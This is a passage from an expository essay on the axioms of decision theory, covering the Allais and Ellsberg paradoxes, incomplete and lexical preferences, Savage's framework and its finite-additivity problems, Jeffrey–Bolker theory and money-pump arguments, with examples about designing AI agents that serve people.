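Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. By their reconstruction, about 59% of the people in Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's well-known 1979 experiment made choices like A and D. The results varied greatly elsewhere, as some of the experiments by Conlisk (1989), Huck and Müller (2012) and Baillon and colleagues (2016) show:

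| Experiment | Top prize in 2010 dollars | Fits expected utility | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, usual format | 8.8 million, imaginary | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, lotteries in three steps | 8.8 million, imaginary | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 5.7 million, imaginary | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 28, real | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
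| Huck and Müller, students | 28, real | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues, students | 23, real | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

The pattern is common when the prizes are huge and imaginary, and much rarer when the experimenter pays out small sums. It is also rarer when the lotteries are described in steps. This supports Savage, because people are more likely to ignore the part that two lotteries share when they can see it. The pattern can also reverse, as it did among students in a study by Baillon and colleagues, where the riskier option moved nearly equal probabilities to the best and worst prizes.

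The Allais paradox is fragile, but people still violate independence. Nearly 60% of the students in that last experiment did so, though in the opposite direction from the one Allais predicted. Small prizes may also hide violations. Weber points out that removing the shared prize may make a person more willing to take risks, but not enough to switch options, and a test with only two choices would miss this. Blavatskyy and colleagues also find that choosing A and D becomes more common as real prizes grow. If that trend continues, people will violate independence most often in the decisions that matter most to them.

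### Ellsberg's urn

Allais stated the odds. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a case in which nobody knows them. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball at random, and you may bet on its colour:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
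| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer betting on "red" to betting on "black", and prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both times they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one in three for "red" and two in three for "black or yellow".

These are the weather bets from the discussion of P2 with the labels changed, so P2 requires anyone who prefers "red" to "black" to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No probabilities fit the usual choices either. They would require both P(red) > P(black) and P(red) + P(yellow) < P(black) + P(yellow), but cancelling P(yellow) from the second inequality gives P(red) < P(black), which contradicts the first.

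Ellsberg tried such choices on leading decision theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu obeyed the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, while Howard Raiffa felt guilty about doing so. Savage had changed his choices between Allais's lotteries to fit the axioms, but when Ellsberg last tested him, he wanted to keep his violation even after reflection.

Ellsberg proposed that people make these choices because they consider both their estimates and how far they trust them. He called the lack of trustworthy information "ambiguity" and expected it wherever evidence is scarce, unreliable or conflicting, as with research projects or an unfamiliar opponent. Formenti defends the usual choices as reasonable, at least when the stakes are high enough.

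If you may choose which colour to bet on, a good reply is that you can toss a fair coin and bet on black for heads or yellow for tails. Whatever the proportion of black to yellow, your chance of winning is one in three, the same as for red. Someone who can do this has no reason to pay extra for the red bet. But the reply depends on having both bets available, and few real decisions offer both. A patient who distrusts the evidence for a new drug can't usually bet on its failure instead.

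The usual choices violate Savage's axioms because a bet on black is an act, and P1 and P2 apply to every act. The VNM axioms apply only to lotteries, and a bet on black becomes a lottery only when someone assigns black a probability. The usual choices then violate the VNM axioms too. If that probability is below one in three, "red" beats "black", but "red or yellow" then has a chance above two in three and beats "black or yellow" as well.

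A VNM agent, unlike Savage's, could therefore maximise expected utility when the odds are known and follow some other rule when they are not. The Dutch book argument rules this out only for agents that would buy or sell each bet at the same price. Someone who thinks the urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls might buy a $1 ticket on black for 22 cents or less, sell one for 44 cents or more, and decline any price in between.

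### Goods that people cannot rank

Suppose a graduate is choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a musician, and after months of thought she prefers neither. She would prefer the law career with an extra $500 a year to the same career without it. If she were indifferent between law and music, transitivity would then require her to prefer the better-paid law career to music. But even with the extra $500, she doesn't prefer law to music. She therefore neither prefers one of the original careers nor is indifferent between them, which violates completeness.

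A defender of completeness can reply that the person choosing between the two careers does have a preference but doesn't yet know what it is. That is plausible if more information about the careers would decide the question, but less so if she could know exactly how each life would go and still find that their different merits didn't settle which was better. Robert Aumann questioned completeness in 1962. He thought that, like other axioms, it was inaccurate as a description of real life, but that, unlike them, it was hard to accept even as a norm.

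*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) shows that dropping only completeness, though it seems a natural choice, creates a problem of its own. A consumer likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She could trade two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges, and she has no preference between either trade and keeping what she has. If a coin toss decides which trade she makes, she gains one apple and one orange on average, and she would certainly like one more of each. Should she prefer the coin toss to keeping what she has?

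In the usual theories of incomplete preferences, an agent has several utility functions and prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. Suppose the consumer thinks an orange could reasonably be worth anywhere from a third of an apple to three apples. If an orange is worth r apples, the first trade is worth 4 − 2r apples and the second is worth 4r − 2. Each is positive for some reasonable values of r and negative for others, so she can't rank either trade against what she has. She still can't rank the first trade if a fifth apple is added to it. But the coin toss is worth the average of the two trades, 1 + r apples, which is positive for every reasonable value of r, so under these theories she should take it.

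Lederman finds this hard to accept, because the consumer will come home with the result of one trade or the other, and she prefers neither to what she started with. Under a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance, an agent should strictly prefer one lottery to another only if it strictly prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. An agent with complete preferences satisfies this automatically if it obeys the most basic dominance principle. But Lederman proves that, given some other plausible conditions, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. Lederman keeps Negative Dominance, weakens independence, and proves that the resulting theory is consistent.

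One can instead keep independence and say that the consumer has an excellent reason to take the coin toss, since it is the better choice at every exchange rate she considers reasonable. If so, she gives up only the principle that a good lottery must contain a good prize. Dropping completeness therefore forces a choice between independence and this principle, which does not arise when preferences are complete.

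Keeping completeness also has a drawback, because the AI's designer must pick an exchange rate for the consumer, which the AI will then apply everywhere. At one apple per orange, it would make both trades without asking her. If it had rated the graduate's two careers equal, it would also let the $500 decide between them. The graduate's own choice would show only which career she took, not that the other was worse or that a small bonus should have changed her mind. Economists who identify preference with choice may still see nothing wrong with the AI's approach, because she has to choose some career in the end.

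### Priorities that no sum outweighs

Some people say that no amount of money justifies any added risk to life. Taken literally, this gives safety lexical priority over money, which means that money matters only when choosing between equally safe options.

Suppose an agent prefers $10 to getting nothing, but prefers getting nothing to any lottery between $10 and death that carries a chance of death, however small. The von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom forbids this ranking because it requires some lottery between $10 and death to be exactly as good as getting nothing. For this agent, every lottery with a chance of death is worse than getting nothing, and a certain $10 is better. Savage's P6 also excludes the ranking.

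The standard reply is that people cross the street to pick up a $10 bill. They also drive to cheaper shops and take slightly more dangerous jobs for better pay. If a worker accepts an extra one-in-20,000 risk of death each year for no less than $500, she is trading risk against money at a rate of $10 million per expected death. This shows that she doesn't give safety lexical priority over money, but it doesn't show that she shouldn't. She might later decide that she had been reckless. Few people think crossing a street is reckless, though, and a strict priority would have consequences they like even less. Almost every option changes somebody's risk of death slightly, so two options would almost never tie on risk. An AI with this priority would therefore spend its whole budget on even the smallest available reduction in risk, without considering the cost.

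An obvious compromise, ignoring very small risks, violates transitivity and so satisfies neither system. Suppose an AI picks the cheaper of two options when their risks differ by less than one in a million, and the safer one otherwise. We offer it a thousand successive changes to a design, each of which saves a dollar and raises the risk of death by one in two million. The AI prefers every new version to the last, but it prefers the original to the final version, which adds a risk of one in 2,000.

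A very large but finite weight on death works better. If the AI counts a death as a loss of 10¹⁵ dollars, it will accept a risk of death for a gain of $10 only if the risk is below one in 10¹⁴. In practice, this gives the person who wanted a lexical priority nearly everything they asked for, so continuity requires them to give up less than independence or completeness does. Someone who still wants a strict priority can drop VNM continuity and compare outcomes by lists of numbers, as Hausner did. Dropping continuity is harder in Savage's system, because P6 also turns comparisons of likelihood into numerical probabilities. The designer would have to keep P6 for that purpose but stop applying it to matters of life and death.

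### What people do when they see the conflict

If people regarded their violations as mistakes, an AI that corrected them would be helping. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether people do regard them that way in 1974, with 29 people and an imaginary version of Allais's choices. People who had violated independence read an argument for Savage's position, and those who had obeyed it read one for Allais's. When they all chose again, Allais's pattern was still the most common.

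Their sample was small and the choices were not for real money, but a later version with 147 people and real payments had a similar result. Of the 60 people who had violated independence, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 violated it after reading Allais's, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61. Before the arguments, violations had gone in both directions about equally often, but afterwards 50 of the 61 violators followed Allais's pattern.

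Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, to judge the axioms before seeing any particular lotteries. Participants saw a series of rules, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. For each rule, they could let it make a choice for them or choose themselves, and one of their decisions in the experiment determined their pay. To detect people who would agree to anything, the list also included a reversed form of each axiom. For independence, 83% accepted the axiom and 14% accepted its reverse.

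People then chose between lotteries that the experimenters had picked to provoke violations, and 75% of those who had accepted independence violated it. On a final screen, each person saw the rule beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or do neither. A second experiment tested independence on 500 people online.

| Rule accepted and then broken | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
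|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Reversed independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Across all six axioms in the study, people changed their choices in 47% of violations and gave up the axiom in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that violations are often mistakes. The evidence is much weaker for independence. In the laboratory, people left nearly half of their violations unchanged, and online, they changed their choices to fit the reversed axiom exactly as often as to fit the real one. Some of those corrections may therefore reflect a willingness to follow any rule shown on the screen.

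*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data axiom by axiom, accounting for the fact that many violations came from the same people. Only two axioms drew more corrections than their reversed forms: transitivity and the axiom that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice. The paper found no evidence that people regard violations of independence as mistakes. Its new experiment, with 451 people, tested only the axiom about removing options.

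One explanation is that independence is harder to understand because it involves mixtures of lotteries. People may leave a conflict alone because they can't see it or are tired of revising. But in the online experiment, people who scored above average on a test of careful reasoning gave up independence about as often as they changed their choices (30% of the time against 27%). Below-average scorers changed their choices about twice as often as they gave up the axiom (36% against 17%). These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone who thinks clearly about independence will accept it.

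Other evidence is more favorable to the axioms. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement, showed them where they had been inconsistent, and let them reconsider. On average, the revised choices fitted almost all the axioms better. But only a handful of experiments have tried to distinguish mistakes from deliberate violations, as *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment could not test completeness, because people had to choose one lottery or the other and couldn't report that they found the two impossible to compare.

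Savage could reply that a norm doesn't depend on how many people accept it. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that Savage's case relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted. In Shafer's view, an expected utility analysis compares a decision to a gambler's choice in a game of pure chance, and the comparison is more convincing for some decisions than for others. For an AI meant to serve people, the evidence matters even if Savage was right about rationality. It supports correcting someone's circular preferences on their behalf, since most people would correct their own, but it doesn't support correcting their violations of independence.

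### Rules that allow the forbidden choices

Two rival theories each allow one of these patterns while keeping most of the axioms. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which she set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), allows Allais's. It starts from the worst outcome a gamble could give and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If the worst outcome is x and the agent gets something better, y, with probability p, the gamble is worth

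u(x) + r(p)[u(y) − u(x)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements it may not get. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for Allais's three prizes, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901, so the agent prefers A to B. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so it prefers D to C.

Buchak's agent still has one utility function and one set of probabilities, and it never prefers a lottery that gives a worse chance of reaching every prize level. It obeys the sure-thing principle only among acts that rank the states in the same order from worst to best. In Allais's example, tickets 12 to 100 are better than ticket 1 under B but worse under C, so the restricted principle doesn't apply. But the theory can't accommodate Ellsberg's urn, because its agent still has a definite probability for black. It prefers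 to bet on whichever of red and black it thinks likelier, whether or not yellow also wins.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's rule, from 1989, handles the urn by giving up the single set of probabilities. As Formenti presents it, the agent has a set C of probability distributions and values each act f at its worst expected utility over the set:

V(f) = the minimum, over all p in C, of the expected utility of f under p.

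Suppose the agent thinks any mix of black and yellow balls is possible, and winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0. "Red" is worth 1/3, and "black" is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3. These values give the choices Ellsberg described. If the agent were sure that the urn held at least 20 black and 20 yellow balls, "black" would rise to 2/9 and "red or yellow" to 5/9, but its choices would stay the same.

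This agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, but it satisfies independence only for mixtures with options whose odds are known. It can value a mixture of bets on unknown colours more than either bet. For example, tossing a coin to choose between "black" and "yellow" guarantees a one-in-three chance of winning, which neither bet does alone. When every probability is known, C contains a single distribution and the rule reduces to expected utility. The agent then satisfies all the VNM axioms, so it can't make Allais's choices.

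The worst-case rule can be too cautious, because it gives full weight to the least favourable distribution in C and none to distributions outside C. A later version, by Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini, reduces this caution. It takes the minimum over every distribution, but first adds a penalty to the expected utility under those the agent finds less credible, so an implausible distribution seldom determines the minimum. Like Buchak's rule and the original worst-case rule, it assigns a single number to every option, so none of the three can represent the preferences of the graduate who can't rank her two careers, or of anyone who thinks that no sum of money outweighs a risk to life.

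## What Savage assumes about states, acts and probabilities

Savage derives probabilities from preferences between acts, and his proof works only if the agent ranks a vast number of acts that nobody could ever perform. The VNM axioms take probabilities as given, so they avoid the problems that this requirement creates.

### Every outcome in every state

A constant act gives the same outcome in every state. Savage's proof assumes that every outcome has a constant act, though he never listed this as a postulate, as Gaifman and Liu point out. In the omelet example, one outcome is a six-egg omelet and one state is that the sixth egg is rotten. The cook must therefore rank an act that makes a good six-egg omelet out of five good eggs and a rotten one. A traveller whose flight may be cancelled must likewise rank an act that gets her there by plane even if it is cancelled. She has to compare this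 miracle with her ordinary options precisely enough to give it a utility, which is harder than imagining it.

The VNM axioms also require the agent to consider getting a six-egg omelet for certain. But a lottery doesn't include states, so the cook can imagine that all six eggs are good.

Gaifman and Liu prove that, for finite gambles, two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent prefers one to the other. Suppose the traveller could stay at home or visit a friend nearby whether or not her flight runs, and we give these outcomes utilities of 0 and 1. She thinks the flight has a 0.8 probability of running. She is indifferent between two plans. Under the first, she flies if the flight runs and stays at home otherwise. Under the second, she visits her friend if some event of probability 0.6 happens and stays at home otherwise, where the event can happen only if the flight runs. Arriving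 by plane then has a utility of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and she never has to think about arriving on a cancelled flight.

Gaifman and Liu's proof also removes Savage's requirement that, for any infinite sequence of events, "at least one of these happens" is also an event. Savage himself found this requirement peculiar, since he didn't want to assume that probabilities add up over infinite sequences, but he saw no other way to complete his proof. Without it, the agent needs only a countable list of events, which may include none with a probability of exactly 1/2.

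Their theorem, however, covers only finite gambles. Extending it to infinite ones would take a modified P7, which they leave for others to find. Savage's own P7 relies heavily on constant acts, because it compares one act with each outcome of another, holding that outcome fixed across a whole event. A designer who is content with P1 to P6 can therefore avoid most of the miracles, but there is no proof that does so with P7 included.

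### Money in sickness and in health

P3 and P4 restrict how tastes can vary with the state. Suppose a man has a 0.4 probability of falling ill next month. Ten dollars would be less use to him then, but $10,000 would pay for an operation. His prizes have these values, compared with winning nothing in the same state of health:

| Prize | Value if he is healthy | Value if he is ill |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | 0.5 |
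| $10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the prize is $10, he would rather bet on staying healthy (expected utility 0.6 × 1 = 0.6) than on falling ill (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If it is $10,000, he would rather bet on falling ill (400 against 60). This violates P4, which requires that the size of the prize not affect which event he bets on. If he would rather ski than rest when healthy, but would rather rest than ski when ill, he also violates P3. Neither preference seems unreasonable, and the first is a good reason to buy health insurance.

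The VNM axioms allow both, because "$10,000 while ill" and "$10,000 while healthy" can be different outcomes. Savage could describe the outcomes this way too, as he did for the woman choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket. But his axioms require a constant act for every outcome, so some act would have to give the man $10,000 while ill in the states where he is healthy. The more fully we describe the outcomes, the more of these contradictory acts he has to rank. Gaifman and Liu's version helps because only two outcomes have to be available in both sickness and health.

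A different kind of taste satisfies all of Savage's axioms but distorts the probabilities. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to be ill or healthy next month, and illness would halve the value of every prize to her. She prefers a $100 bet on health to a $100 bet on illness because the money would be worth twice as much to her if she were healthy. Savage's method assumes that $100 is worth the same in both states, so it attributes her preference to her beliefs and gives health a probability of 2/3. That probability, combined with utilities that are the same in both states, correctly predicts all her choices.

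Infinitely many combinations of probabilities and utilities give the same ranking of acts. To get another one, we can multiply each state's probability by its own positive number, divide all the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that each outcome is worth the same in every state, and no choice between his acts can test that assumption.

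This causes trouble if an AI learns the woman's preferences from her choices and then tries to improve on her beliefs. It infers that she gives illness a probability of 1/3, estimates 1/2 from medical records, and corrects the supposed error. It now considers the two $100 bets equally good, and would swap her bet on health for one that pays $101 if she is ill. She already agreed with the medical records, so the correction only makes the AI's model of her preferences less accurate. A VNM agent would have kept her probabilities separate from the values of the four outcomes, although someone would have had to supply the probabilities.

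*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* recovers the probabilities by observing more kinds of choice. Its agent chooses both bets on results and actions that affect how likely those results are, and can wait for evidence before choosing. These choices reveal which bets would leave the agent equally well off whatever happens. For example, a woman whose bet fully compensated her for being ill would have no reason to pay for a vaccine. But unlike Savage's theory, this one lets actions change the probabilities of events.

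### Why the probabilities are only finitely additive

Savage counts every set of states as an event and every assignment of outcomes to states as an act. His axioms also imply that every event of positive probability can be split into less probable events, so no single state can have positive probability. If there are countably many states, so that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, their probabilities are all zero and can't add up to 1. The agent's probabilities are then finitely additive but not countably additive, as with the random integer. *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (Wakker, 1993) gives an example in which the states are the fractions above 0 and up to 1, and the probability of an interval is its length. An agent with these probabilities can satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

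With uncountably many states, whether probabilities can be countably additive depends on which axioms of set theory we accept. Wakker notes that countable additivity is impossible under the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Without that hypothesis, Wakker adds, countably additive probabilities might exist, but nobody could construct them.

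### A prize in every state, worth nothing

As we saw with the random integer, one act can be better than another in every state and still have the same expected utility. For example, if act f yields 1/n units of utility in state n and act g yields none, both have an expected utility of zero. This is because f yields less than any given positive amount in all but finitely many states, and those exceptions have a total probability of zero.

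P7 is too weak a form of dominance to break this tie, and P6 and P7 together require it. Suppose the agent strictly preferred f to g. By P6, it would still prefer f if we added to g a prize of 1 in some event of small positive probability, say 0.01. The improved g is a finite gamble worth 0.01, so f would be better than a certain 0.005. But f pays less than 0.005 in every state after the 200th, and the first 200 states have total probability zero, so P7 implies that f is no better than a certain 0.005.

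An agent that satisfies only P1 to P6 can prefer f to receiving nothing. But the argument from P6 still applies, so the agent must then also prefer f to some fixed prize that is larger than almost everything f could pay.

Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, showed that ties like this are typical of Savage's theory. They arise whenever the agent's utilities fill an interval and its probabilities are, roughly, ones somebody could construct. They don't arise between acts with finitely many outcomes, because some improvement of a fixed size then has a positive probability.

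In 2026, Shuo Li and Jingni Yang proved a more general result, which Li describes in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*. It concerns strict dominance, the principle that one act is strictly better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and strictly better throughout some non-null event. The outcomes are all the real numbers in some interval, with larger numbers better. If there are countably many states, no preferences satisfy P1 to P7 and strict dominance. The same holds for uncountably many states if we accept the axiom of constructibility, under which every set can be built in stages from explicit definitions.

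The proof has three steps:

1. Every single state is null. If there are countably many states, some event of positive probability therefore splits into an infinite sequence of null pieces. For uncountably many states, the proof uses constructibility to find such an event.
2. Start with an act that always gives the same outcome x, chosen so that slightly better outcomes have only slightly more utility. In the nth null piece, replace x with a better outcome whose utility is higher by less than 1/n.
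3. The expected improvement is zero, for the same reason that f is worth nothing, so the two acts are equally good.

Wakker already established much of this, and Stinchcombe (1997) worked through an example on the integers in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*. Li and Yang add that, under their assumptions, the failure affects every probability Savage's axioms could produce. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, lists what would block the construction: countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom, or a restriction on the acts, outcomes or states. But we can't simply add the dominance axiom to P1 to P7, because no agent could satisfy all eight axioms under Li and Yang's assumptions.

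### How much an agent can lose

The agent loses very little by treating f and g as tied. Stinchcombe points out that, for any positive amount, however small, f beats g by less than that amount with probability 1. Li also concedes in the post that exploiting the tie requires further assumptions.

Finitely additive probabilities can lead to worse losses, and Stinchcombe describes two. The philosopher Ernest Adams devised the first in 1962. An agent assigns each positive integer n a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. These add up to only 1/2, and the other half is spread so evenly that no single integer gets any of it. For each n, we offer the agent a bet that pays it 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ whatever happens but costs it 0.9 if n comes up. Each bet has a positive expected value, so the agent wants it. If it takes them all, it receives 0.5 in total but loses 0.9 whichever integer comes up, for a certain net loss of 0.4.

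The second example, by Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish, needs only two trades, so it avoids the objection that nobody could make infinitely many bets. Somebody tosses a fair coin, and a machine then prints a positive integer. After tails, the probability of n is 1/2ⁿ. After heads, it is half that, and the remaining probability of 1/2 is again spread evenly over the integers. Every number is therefore twice as likely after tails as after heads. The agent knows that seeing the number will make it more confident of tails, but for now it considers heads and tails equally likely. It has a ticket that is worth 60 units of utility on tails and nothing on heads, and we offer to exchange the ticket for a certain 35 units.

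| | Before the number appears | After any number |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of tails | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of the ticket | 30 | 40 |
| Value of the certain prize | 35 | 35 |

The agent pays a little to exchange the ticket for the certain prize and then, whatever number it sees, pays again to get the ticket back. Some states in this version have positive probability, which Savage's axioms rule out, but Stinchcombe notes that both examples can be adapted so that none do.

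Lin lost her $50 in much the same way, but her loss depended on unbounded utility. The agent with the coin violates the countable sure-thing principle even though no prize is worth more than 60. P1 to P7 imply that utility is bounded, but an agent who satisfies them can still suffer the kind of loss that made the bound attractive.

### Fewer events, ordinary probabilities

The usual remedy is to have the agent assign probabilities only to a restricted family of events and to require countable additivity. The family must contain the complement of each of its events, and for any infinite sequence of them, the event that at least one happens. Savage said his results would still hold with such a family. In 1964, the statistician Cesáreo Villegas found a condition on likelihood comparisons that makes the probabilities countably additive:

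If each event in the sequence A₁, A₂, … contains the one before it, and none of them is more likely than B, then the event that at least one of them happens is no more likely than B.

The random integer violates this because, for every n, "the number is at most n" is no more likely than an impossible event, yet the number is certain to be at most some n. Wakker notes that Kenneth Arrow used Villegas's condition in 1965 to give an elegant version of Savage's theorem with countable additivity.

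Under this version, f is better than nothing, and neither of the two losing sequences of bets can arise. It requires uncountably many states, such as the infinite sequences of coin tosses, because countably many states of probability zero would have a total probability of zero. The agent also has no view about acts that depend on the excluded events. Li objects that an artificial general intelligence should, by definition, be able to evaluate every act. The restriction seems harmless in practice, because we can include every event whose occurrence a program could check. Stinchcombe adds that it leaves the agent free to change what an act gives in any single state.

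Stinchcombe prefers to enlarge the set of states. He assigns the probability missing from the integers to extra states that lie beyond all of them. In the random integer example, these states have all the probability, and f yields exactly zero there. The agent is then right to be indifferent between f and g, since f is better only in an event of probability zero.

Neither remedy removes the bound on utility, because the proof of the bound uses a St. Petersburg act with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which already add up to 1.

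### When the act changes the state

Savage also needs the state of the world not to depend on what the agent does. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) makes this explicit by assuming that neither the options on offer nor the agent's decision alters the state. Suppose an AI must decide whether to publish a warning that a bank is weak:

| Act | The bank fails | The bank survives |
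|---|---|---|
| Publish | 1 | 11 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 10 |

Publishing is better by 1 in both columns, so by the sure-thing principle, an agent should publish. But publishing the warning could start a run on the bank. If it raises the probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.6, publishing has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5, while silence has 0.9 × 10 = 9. A VNM agent can handle this case because publishing and staying silent are two lotteries with different probabilities.

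In Savage's framework, we can describe the states as ways the bank might respond. It might fail whatever the AI does, survive whatever the AI does, fail only after a warning, or fail only without one. The AI's decision doesn't affect which of these is true. But with four states and four outcomes, the AI has to rank 4⁴ = 256 acts, only two of which it can perform. One of the others is the constant act whose outcome in every state is that the AI publishes a warning and the bank fails, even in the state where the bank survives whatever the AI does.

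This is harder still for an AI that is part of the world it predicts. Suppose the bank's regulator runs a copy of the AI to find out what it will do. A full description of the state includes the copy's answer. The AI must still rank publishing in a state where the copy stays silent, although this would require two identical programs to respond differently to the same input. We could leave the copy's answer out of the state, but the regulator's response may depend on it.

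### Jeffrey and Bolker's alternative

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which draws on mathematics by Ethan Bolker, avoids these problems by having the agent rank propositions. "I publish", "the bank fails" and "I publish and the bank fails" all belong to the same ranking. The desirability of a proposition, V, measures how much the agent would welcome learning that it was true. If A and B can't both be true, then

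V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of publishing is therefore the average desirability of what might happen, weighted by the probabilities given that the AI publishes. With the numbers above, it is 5. The theory doesn't require constant acts, or states that are independent of acts. "I win $10,000 and am ill" can have any desirability.

Its central axiom is averaging: if A and B can't both be true and A is better than B, then "A or B" ranks between them. Another axiom, impartiality, provides a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally good, and C is better than both and incompatible with them. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", then A and B should be equally probable, and the axiom requires every other suitable C to give the same result. The theory still requires propositions that the agent can divide without end, just as P6 requires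 events that can be divided this way.

Kennaway notes in a comment on *Utility need not be bounded* that these axioms exclude infinite utility but allow unbounded utility. Jeffrey's agent, unlike Savage's, ranks only the propositions that describe its world, which need not include a St. Petersburg gamble.

Gaifman and Liu think the theory has serious problems of its own. The best known is that it treats an act as evidence. If the AI mostly publishes warnings about banks that are already weak, then its publishing a warning is evidence that the bank is weak. This makes publishing look worse under the theory even if warnings never cause a run, unless the AI has already taken account of whatever prompts it to publish. The AI must also assign probabilities to its own acts while it is still deciding between them.

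The theory also determines the agent's probabilities less precisely than Savage's does. Suppose that all desirabilities lie between −1 and 1, and a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0. We can replace P and V with

P′(A) = P(A) × [1 + V(A)/2] and V′(A) = V(A) / [1 + V(A)/2].

The new numbers obey the averaging formula and rank every proposition as before. But they can represent quite different beliefs:

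| | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank survives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| The bank fails | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The AI's preferences between propositions cannot show whether it considers failure as likely as survival or only a third as likely. The ambiguity disappears if desirability is unbounded in both directions, because 1 + V(A)/2 would then be negative for some propositions, making their new probabilities negative too. The same happens with any other number in place of 2. If desirability is bounded, the designer needs another source of information about the AI's beliefs, such as its forecasts.

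## Whether an AI must satisfy the axioms, and whether present systems do

If capable AI systems came to obey the axioms whatever their designers wanted, the drawbacks described so far would be unavoidable. The usual argument for expecting this is that an agent that violates an axiom can be exploited with a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Money pumps work well against violations of some axioms and not at all against violations of others, and each relies on assumptions about how the agent makes decisions over time.

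### A pump for cyclic preferences

Suppose an AI that books holidays prefers Berlin to Athens, Cairo to Berlin and Athens to Cairo, and will pay $10 for each swap to a city it prefers. It has $100 and a ticket to Athens. A trader swaps Athens for Berlin, Berlin for Cairo and Cairo for Athens, which leaves the AI with its original ticket and $70, and after ten swaps in total it has no money left.

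Looking ahead protects the AI from this trader. Suppose it knows that he will make these three offers and will leave as soon as it refuses one. It would accept the third, so if it accepted the second, it would end up with Athens and have paid $30. It would rather have Berlin for $10, so it refuses the second offer.

A cleverer trader can exploit an AI that looks ahead. He offers the AI a Cairo ticket for $10. If it declines, it can have a Berlin ticket free, and if it declines that too, it can choose between free tickets to Cairo and Athens. The AI reasons backwards from the last step, where it would take Athens. At the second step it would therefore take Berlin, which it prefers to Athens. This makes the first step a choice between Cairo for $10 and Berlin for free. The AI prefers Cairo even at that price, so it pays $10 for a ticket it could have had free by declining twice and then choosing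 Cairo.

This argument requires that $10 is too little to reverse any of the preferences, that they stay fixed, and that the AI can't commit itself to a plan. If it could commit, it would decline twice and take the free Cairo ticket. But traders are common and commitment is hard, so an AI with cyclic preferences would probably lose money.

### A pump for independence

Suppose an agent makes the usual choices in Allais's problem and also prefers a certain 100 million francs to a 10/11 chance of 500 million. It owns Allais's option C, which pays 100 million if one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn. Option D pays 500 million if one of tickets 2 to 11 is drawn. The draw has two stages, and the first reveals only whether the winning number is 11 or lower.

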